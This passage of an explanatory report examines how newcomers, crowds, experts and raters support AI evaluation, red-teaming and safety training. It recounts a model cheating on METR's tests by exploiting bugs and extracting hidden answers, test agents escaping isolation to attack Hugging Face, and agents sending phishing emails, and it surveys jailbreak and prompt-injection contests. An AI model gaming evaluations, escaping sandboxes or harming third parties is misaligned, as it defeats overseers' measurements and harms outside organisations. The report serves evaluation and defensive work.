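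Two cases suggest how long newcomers take to get up to speed. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, an iOS engineer changing careers describes adding a moral reasoning benchmark to Inspect Evals within three weeks, with help from an AI coding assistant. The programming language was unfamiliar, but the work otherwise felt close to the old job. The engineer thought that creating an evaluation was probably one of the easier tasks and that maintaining the framework would be more interesting. Arcadia Impact mentions a software engineer with twenty years' experience who volunteered in July 2024 and had become the project's main senior engineer under contract by January 2025. Judging by these two successes, a strong engineer may need about three weeks to make a first reviewed contribution and about six months to become someone the project relies on, although people who give up rarely write about it.

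METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, uses outsiders in a way that requires almost no safety training. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR drew on timings from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while software recorded their screens and voices, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The rest included failures, tasks outside the study and attempts with forbidden AI tools, so the share left out isn't an error rate.

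The result could mislead even if the professionals did their part well. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor who wrote one of the tasks objects that participants could drop a task when they were stuck, and that METR mostly stopped them at around eight hours. Since only successful attempts count, difficult tasks will tend to look shorter than they are, and recruiting more professionals under the same rules would not have fixed this. No participant finished the contributor's own task, so METR based its estimate of the task's length mainly on the hours one playtester reported.

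METR has also paid outsiders to write tasks. In *Bounty: diverse hard tasks for LLM agents*, it asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, ideally including some over twenty, with no bugs or loopholes that would make success or failure meaningless. Writers had to keep instructions and solutions off the public web and turn off their ChatGPT history, to keep the material out of training data. A good programmer can easily follow that last rule but probably wouldn't think of it.

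Newcomers could also audit existing benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit built on Inspect, uses language models to flag multiple-choice questions that may have leaked into training data, that a model could answer by a shortcut, or that are badly written. An experienced writer of school exams should be able to check many of these flags within days, although there seems to be no published trial of this. Other flaws could be found by hand only by a skilled security researcher. In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for roughly 30–40% of the programs. Impossible tasks can cause problems besides wrong scores, as OpenAI learned in July 2026.

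### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR tried to use an established evaluation to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same agent software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

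METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR (2026) did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

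A newcomer with METR's written definition of cheating could have helped to sort the attempts. But a newcomer team that trusted the automatic scorer would have counted the cheating as success and reported a number nearly 24 times as high as METR's usual rule gives. A careful scientist might instead have made the mistake of throwing out the contaminated data. That is sound practice in most laboratories, but here it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

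METR still had to assess the risk. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This required knowledge of many earlier models and a willingness to set aside the number the evaluation was meant to produce. A manual probably could not have prepared a newcomer to do this in a week.

### Tests that reached real organisations

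A wrong score can be corrected later, but an evaluation can also cause harm while it is running. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents all downloaded software through the same internal service, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart and could be used to reach the internet. Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through the shared service, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI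 had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, which is common when testers want to see what a model can do. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI isolated each agent but overlooked a service that they shared, gave many of them tasks with no honest solution, and removed a safeguard without making the isolation strong enough to replace it. A newcomer using a sandbox checklist might have found nothing wrong. Experienced OpenAI staff missed the problem too, even though an outage on 4 July had led them to investigate the shared service and replace it with a fresh copy before restarting the tests.

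UK AISI had a smaller problem of the same kind. According to SoftwareSeni's *AI model risk and rogue agents*, a second-hand account, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, including phishing emails to real people. After the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) searched its own evaluations and reported that an initial scan had found no case of an agent hacking a third party.

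Newcomers therefore shouldn't launch tests of agents with hacking skills on short notice, however good their instructions are. Those with a background in network security may be very useful for double-checking that the test environment is isolated, because they are used to asking what else a machine is connected to.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the independent investigation. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their original agreement was for two days.

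The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even at only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, each transcript would have taken one person about 50 hours to read. Forty newcomers reading full-time would have needed around forty weeks to read them all. The investigators instead gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

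These AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. That is the best argument for having newcomers on such a team. They could have opened the passages that an AI analyst cited, checked whether the summary matched, and passed any doubtful summaries to an investigator.

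A patient newcomer could also have traced messages back to the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how complete the set was. They took a random sample of 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample, concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied far more data. The investigators' experience mattered for suspecting that the set was incomplete and thinking of a simple way to test it.

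Newcomers would have struggled to understand the messages, which required a lot of context that the investigators had little time to explain. Access was also tightly limited, and METR's people could not run the main model involved or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts and the ability to run every model involved. A few newcomers who already had clearance and some practice with transcripts could probably have helped by the second or third visit, but it's doubtful that anyone who volunteered on 29 July could have.

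### Ten newcomers, one week

Suppose a company releases a new model on Monday, and ten engineers and scientists with no evaluation experience have five days to test it. They work in five pairs, and each pair runs a different question-and-answer evaluation from Inspect Evals with 500 questions. The model is public and has no tools or internet access, so nothing it writes can affect another system. One experienced evaluator supervises. The hours in the table are guesses.

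| Day | The newcomers | The expert's check | Expert's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Install the software and rerun an older model, looking only at its total score | Compare the total with the published score before anyone tests the new model | 2 |
| Tuesday | Write down the settings, the split of questions and the rules for odd cases; try a few questions | Approve each pair's plan | 4 |
| Wednesday | Adjust prompts on the tuning questions | Spend an hour on each evaluation trying to get a better score | 5 |
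| Thursday | Do the final run and read 750 transcripts | Reread 75 of them, and every one that looks like cheating | 4 |
| Friday | Calculate the intervals and write up the results | Decide what the team may conclude | 3 |

An expert's check on Tuesday could easily save the exercise. Under the International Network's rule of thumb, a pair would tune on 350 to 400 questions and keep only 100 to 150 for the final run. With 100 questions and a score near 60%, the margin of error is almost ten points either way, too wide to show most differences between models. The Network mentions only in a footnote that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. The expert would probably tell the pair to tune on 100 questions and keep 400, which cuts the margin to about five points.

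On Wednesday the expert tries to beat the newcomers' prompts. If she raises a score by fifteen points in an hour, the pair had not elicited the model's full ability and should redo that step. If she gains only a point or two, she can have some confidence in their work, though she may have overlooked the same technique they did.

On Thursday each newcomer reads 75 transcripts, which takes just under four hours at three minutes each. If they have misjudged one transcript in twenty, the expert's random sample of 75 has a 98% chance of including at least one mistake. If they have misjudged one in a hundred, the chance is only 53%. She therefore also rereads every transcript that looks like cheating, where a rare mistake could matter more than many common ones elsewhere.

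She could probably have started all five runs alone in an afternoon, because the commands already exist. But reading 750 transcripts would have taken her about 37 hours, and working with the team takes her 18. So by the end of their first week, the newcomers save her more time than they take, as long as she would otherwise have read the transcripts herself. If another model comes out the following Monday, the team can reuse its software and most of its plans, and her share of the work should fall to about 12 hours.

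## What do outside experts and volunteers add to red-teaming and risk assessment?

An established evaluation finds only the problems its designers thought to test for. Red-teamers look for the rest, and AI companies have brought in outsiders to help since at least 2022. Some are domain experts, who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. Others are skilled attackers, who get past safeguards that stop nearly everyone else. Companies can also use large crowds, since a thousand people will try things that a team of ten would not. A crisis team could use crowds and attackers within days if a platform for them already exists. Domain experts can start as quickly, but they need a colleague who knows the model, and somebody should test their predictions.

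### Large crowds

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, most of whom it found through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to make chatbots say harmful things. The workers got a few example topics, a warning about upsetting content, and advice to be creative. They could finish a set of five conversations in about half an hour, so a newcomer could produce something usable on the first morning. In total they made 38,961 attacks.

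About 50 people made roughly 80% of those attacks. Pay partly explains this, because workers earned money for each set and some reused one formula repeatedly. But Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each person's skill separately from their output, and found that some were particularly effective.

The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff, who also attacked the models informally, found a successful type of attack that wasn't in the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues had left code out of the instructions because they didn't want to limit people's creativity, and they admit they don't know the right balance between guidance and freedom. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how instructions affect what red-teamers find. A crisis team that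 wants a variety of attacks should probably give different groups different instructions.

Somebody also has to check what a crowd finds, which can take as long as finding it. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming project with paid American participants, the attacks took 1,614 hours and annotating the results took 1,622. Checkers don't always agree, either. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the attacker's. Agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the question was only whether the attack succeeded.

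Public contests now avoid much of this work by having software judge the attacks first. An early contest, at the DEF CON hackers' convention in 2023, let the public attack eight models from leading AI organisations. Gray Swan, a security company, has since run contests online. Its contest of March and April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies, drew almost 2,000 people, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, with new tasks each week. An automated judge ruled on each claim within moments, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to human experts at the government institutes. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and each of the 22 models failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested.

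A later Gray Swan contest set a harder task: participants had to make an agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people took part over three weeks. They could see the agent's response before asking for a ruling, and they asked 67,634 times. At three minutes per request, a person would have needed about 3,400 hours to judge them all. Instead, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model usually scored whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. The organisers chose the pass mark from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data, so an expert should still check a sample of the rulings.

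The share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant over the three weeks, which suggests that the crowd hadn't run out of ideas. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may be small variations on earlier ones.

### Skilled attackers

Anthropic had people who were good at breaking safeguards test its classifiers, which are separate models that scan a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

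The first challenge was a private bounty, described in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic also asked participants how many hours they had worked, to check its estimates. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months.

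Anthropic then opened a revised system to the public for a week in February 2025. According to its own post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

The public challenge shows that one week can be enough to find a serious failure. It doesn't show that open entry works better than vetting, because the revised system refused fewer harmless questions, the list of forbidden questions was shorter, and an automatic grader gave attackers quicker feedback than a real criminal would get.

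The table compares effort and yield. Its averages per person and its success rates for the two Gray Swan contests are calculated from the published totals.

| Exercise | People | Average effort per person | Yield | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 120 attacks | About 35% successful, by the attackers' own rating | $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations on Mechanical Turk |
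| Anthropic's private bounty | 183 | 26 hours | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 for one |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | 11 hours | Four answered every question, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 in prizes |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 900 attempts | 3.4% of attempts | $171,800 in prizes |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 585 attempts | 3.2% of attempts | $40,000 in prizes |

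Of the 339 people counted in Anthropic's public challenge, four completed it, or about 1.2%. The real share was probably lower, because 339 is also the number who passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out everyone who failed it. If 1.2% of a crisis team's volunteers had the same ability, a group of forty would have a 38% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 200 would have a 91% chance. A team that needs its safeguards tested quickly would probably do better to hold a public contest than to rely on the forty people who happened to write in.

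It is harder to say whether newcomers or repeat participants find the serious failures. Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled people disproportionately influenced their results, but skill isn't the same as experience. Companies do value people who have done it before. When an earlier bounty ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved its participants to a new invite-only programme (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI promised to invite a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers and to review new applicants. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement that covers their findings, so outsiders can't easily learn who succeeds.

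Some evidence suggests that people can do this work without a long apprenticeship. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, including product managers and academics, and more than half had less than a year's experience of it. The interviews don't show how well they did the work. A contest reveals ability quickly, and a supervisor with no time to train attackers can invite the best performers to stay.

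Some people will probably also sign up for reasons other than red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a later version of Anthropic's safeguards, counted only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The other users may have just wanted free access to a model.

These contests now happen often enough that a crisis team might not need to organise its own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's later contest between the end of 2025 and August 2026, plus a separate three-week bounty that several AI developers are sponsoring. But a public contest can't include a model that is too dangerous to show to the public. To test such a model, the team needs attackers who already have a contract and secure access.

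### Domain experts

Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but they usually can't tell whether instructions for making a chemical weapon would work. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked about bombs and drugs, and nobody knew whether those workers could judge the answers. Automated grading doesn't fully solve the problem. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, Claude checked whether each answer shared enough detail with one from a model that had no safeguards. If both models made the same mistake, Claude could count a useless answer as dangerous, whereas a chemist might notice the error.

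Experts can help before anyone writes a prompt by supplying a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what they would need and where they would get stuck. When a model scores highly on biology questions, a biologist is more likely than an engineer to ask who would do the laboratory work, and less likely to assume that the model makes an attack much easier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that assessors should consider access to materials, skills and laboratories as well as a model's knowledge. For computer attacks, security specialists similarly ask whether an attacker could reach the target at all. They can also make test tasks realistic, and might have spotted the impossible tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat.

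Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do. They then recruit outside experts for those areas, and the experts may narrow the areas or add new ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that a model might seek power, while experience with misinformation and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3, which makes images.

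The staff also decide which version of the model the experts will test. Experts can use a version without safeguards to find out what information the model can provide, but it can be awkward to use, and its faults may be gone before release. The finished version is what the public will get, but by then it may be too late to change much. A crisis team should choose the version before it invites anyone, so that it doesn't waste, for example, three days of a virologist's time on an outdated one.

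The briefing describes the model's known abilities, its safeguards, the risks of most interest and how to use the interface. Experts looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those testing a known threat get a more structured task. Both groups record each prompt and answer, with a severity rating and the reason for it. OpenAI can then check the examples against its policies and turn some into automated tests, so an afternoon of a volunteer's work can help test later models too.

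Ahmad and colleagues credit outsiders with some findings that a standard test could easily have missed. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. But OpenAI expects the work to require more knowledge as models improve, since people can judge an answer only if they understand the subject well enough. A biology graduate who could have judged GPT-4's answers may not know enough to judge a 2026 model's. Reading harmful material can also distress people, and others could misuse a working jailbreak, so even a team in a hurry has to arrange psychological support and control who sees the results.

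### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a chatbot would help a beginner do something difficult in a real laboratory, which even a good threat model leaves uncertain. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked alone on five tasks that modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence.

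The study randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four did in the AI group (5.2%) and five did in the internet-only group (6.6%).

This trial needed several kinds of expertise that an AI company's machine-learning staff may not have. Hong and colleagues consulted specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security about the design and the risks of publishing. People who knew laboratory work had to divide a long procedure into tasks and give each one a measurable pass mark. They made the tasks more realistic by having participants choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. An independent statistician handled the random assignment. Two couriers who had no part in the grading collected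 and mixed the samples so that graders couldn't tell which group each came from. Most of this work would be familiar to a hospital trial manager, even one who had never used a language model.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a sizable effect. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what today's models can do.

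The trial's tasks proved considerably harder than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested. But growing human cells was easier than expected, even though it was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge that people gain from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group managed it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos can apparently convey some of what Collins's laser builders learned only from visits and telephone calls.

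A trial this long is of little use in a short crisis. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the results came out almost six months after it ended.

### Do experts without AI experience misjudge models?

A common objection to using domain experts is that they don't know what AI can do. A survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, seems at first to support this. They asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the Hong trial's main result. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 16%. Both predictions were too high, but the virologists' was much further off.

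However, the virologists also expected 30% of the internet-only group to succeed, more than four times the true figure. Since that group didn't use AI, the mistake was in overestimating beginners, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. If we divide each group's forecast for success with AI by its forecast without AI, the virologists expected AI to make success about 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues later estimated 1.4, so the virologists may have been better at predicting what AI adds, despite perhaps being the worst at predicting what novices can do. This comparison is crude because it uses group medians, the trial's estimate is very uncertain, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

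Experts have also made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading biology laboratories, AI and biosecurity workshops, and think tanks, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory research. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

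Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that standard until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The superforecasters had missed this too. So forecasters underestimated a model on a written test and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. A team that adjusted all its experts' forecasts in one direction would have made one of these errors worse.

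Mixed teams seem a better answer, though there is little direct evidence that they make fewer mistakes. Showing that the forecast for 2030 was wrong required people with both a biology test and access to a current model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It describes a human team that gave its AI system only the original problem and did no better than AI systems working alone, so experts may not help unless they share their knowledge with the model. The Hong trial's team combined biologists, security advisers and a researcher from METR, but still misjudged how hard its tasks would be.

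When Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the respondents' estimates of the risk of an epidemic moved closer together. They may have learned something or only moved towards the group. A crisis team should therefore record each expert's prediction before the experts talk to one another.

Suppose a team has a week to find out whether a new model gives more dangerous help with chemistry than its predecessor. Two chemists who have never tested a model first write down what an attacker would find hardest and how well they expect each model to help with it. A colleague who knows the models then tries to get the best possible answers from both. Each chemist independently grades the same 60 answers, half from each model, without knowing which model wrote each one. At ten minutes an answer, the grading takes each chemist ten hours.

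If the new model does better than they predicted, they should revise the threat model. If they disagree about many of the answers, the marking scheme needs work before anyone relies on the scores. By Friday the team could probably say whether the new model gives better answers than the old one. Even if the chemists feel sure that a beginner could follow those answers, the virologists' 30% is a good reason to leave that claim out of the report.

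## Can human feedback for safety training be scaled up in weeks?

Besides using chemists' grades of a model's answers to test it, developers can collect thousands of such grades and use them to train it, for instance to refuse dangerous requests. At least one project has gathered expert feedback on this scale in two months, and recruitment platforms can put people they have already vetted to work within a day. So a team could probably get useful feedback within a month if its questions are narrow and it has already decided what a good answer is, since adding raters won't speed up that decision.

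### How ratings change a model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much quicker than comparing each pair separately.

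OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on the written examples. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so a mistake in the ratings could affect many answers that no rater had seen.

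Raters can also judge parts of an answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), they marked each step of a model's solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels. A reward model trained on individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers alone.

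Many recent projects ask experts for rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A grader, usually another language model, checks answers against each criterion, and developers can use the total score as a reward. Rubrics that one expert writes in an afternoon can guide the grading of thousands of answers. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six experts in travel planning and academic writing supplied rubrics.

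### Writing the guideline

The ARISE-RL experts worked from a handbook that described the task, explained the scoring scale with worked examples, and required each criterion to be a single statement that someone could check independently. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) followed similar rules and also forbade scoring the same medical claim twice. Of its 14 clinicians, two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. A crisis team could divide its work the same way, since only the two people setting the scope need an overview of the whole project.

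Without a shared guideline, competent people can reach opposite conclusions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators each wrote their own rubric for the same questions. On one case their scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

A question can also be too vague for any rater to answer well. OpenAI first asked its InstructGPT contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Potential harm is often what a safety team most wants to know about, so somebody with a threat model has to turn that concern into features that a rater can see in the text.

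### Recruiting and qualifying raters

Companies that supply raters advertise their speed, and some independent reporting supports their claims. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer. Mercor offered her a second project on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. But she had already passed an interview with an AI system and waited several weeks for her first offer. This 45-minute turnaround therefore shows how quickly a company can assign people it has already screened.

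Katya's first project had several hundred people on it, but it stopped two days after she started, and the company cancelled it within days. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes another project where the client tripled the workforce while sharply cutting the time allowed per task and withholding pay for work that ran over. The worker who described it said her onboarding lacked human guidance. Both projects could add people quickly, but we can't tell from that whether the labels were any good.

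Most well-documented projects therefore test raters before relying on them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' judgments with its researchers' and generally looked for 75% agreement. Lightman and colleagues also required 75% agreement, on 30 test questions. *Xpertbench* (2026) used an exam in the expert's field, then a trial task that a senior annotator reviewed. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can do professional work, OpenAI asked for at least four years' experience and then put candidates through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

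A safety team that wants to hire a whole annotation company can have several compete for the work. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), four professional annotation teams completed a pilot in one subject and five did so in another, and the most accurate team in each subject got the work. This approach would suit a crisis if the safety team had already prepared the correct answers for the pilot.

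### Catching mistakes while the work continues

A rater who passes the test may later get careless or misunderstand a new kind of question. Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 problems with known answers into the normal work in each of ten rounds. They removed raters whose quality slipped too far and used common mistakes as teaching material. If a team removes anyone who gets fewer than 15 of 20 hidden questions right, a rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of being removed, and one who is right 60% of the time has an 87% chance.

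Revision can change the task as well as the wording. Lightman and colleagues first asked raters to judge several alternatives for every step, but found that the raters spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. After collecting about 5% of the data, they switched to showing raters mostly solutions that the reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They estimated in a smaller experiment that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. A team that labels everything in its first week can't make this kind of improvement.

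The best-documented rapid effort comes from medicine. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), Ding, Bian and colleagues had 160 physicians from 14 specialties, about 90% of them residents, review questions and explanations for training a medical model. In two months the physicians went through 362,130 candidate items, many written with a language model's help, and kept 311,088, each approved by at least two clinicians.

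That is nearly 3,900 approvals per physician. If they had all worked full-time, they would have had about five minutes per approval, and residents usually have hospital shifts as well. The scores are also a reason for some caution, because about 94% of the scored items got a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 for reasoning structure, and a similar share got a 1 for completeness. Ding and colleagues conclude that these are the main weaknesses of the training items, but hurried raters may also have chosen the middle score by default.

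Other projects look slow only because people worked part-time. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians took five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics. They worked 919 hours in total, which they could have done in a little over a week full-time.

### Measuring agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, teams often check whether raters agree. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, but this can look high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

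κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two newcomers check 100 answers for dangerous content. They both call 85 safe and 3 unsafe. The first alone flags 5 more, and the second alone flags 7. They agree on 88 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.88. The first calls 92% of the answers safe and the second 90%, so by chance they would both say "safe" 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the time and "unsafe" 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.836, and κ = 0.044 / 0.164, or about 0.27. Despite the 88% overall agreement, they agreed on only three of the 15 answers that either of them flagged.

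Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators checked whether reports satisfied specific criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose the better of two reports and scored only 0.43, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. They agreed somewhat more on law and science than on the arts.

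| Source | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | Which answer is better | 73% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experienced professionals | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 16 experts, three per pair | Which report is better | 71% (κ 0.43) |
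| *DRBench Pro* | Ten PhD-level annotators | Whether a report meets one criterion | κ 0.84 |

Raters agreed with one another at almost the same rate in the first three projects, although one used contractors and the others used experts. A separate group of OpenAI contractors who hadn't taken its screening test agreed 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group. A team with inconsistent ratings should probably try asking narrower questions before looking for better-qualified people.

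HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers that involved 262 physicians, offers similar evidence. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of these physicians, who checked answers against fixed criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Seven were unusually harsh, lenient or erratic, but removing their votes reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording made the odds of disagreement about two and a half times as high, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Supplying the missing context is therefore worth trying, but most of the disagreement would remain, because missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variation.

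### When five raters are no better than one

Teams often ask several people to judge the same item and take the majority view. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) kept a criterion only if at least two of three experts voted for it. If raters make mistakes independently, this works well. Suppose each of five raters is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

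- three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
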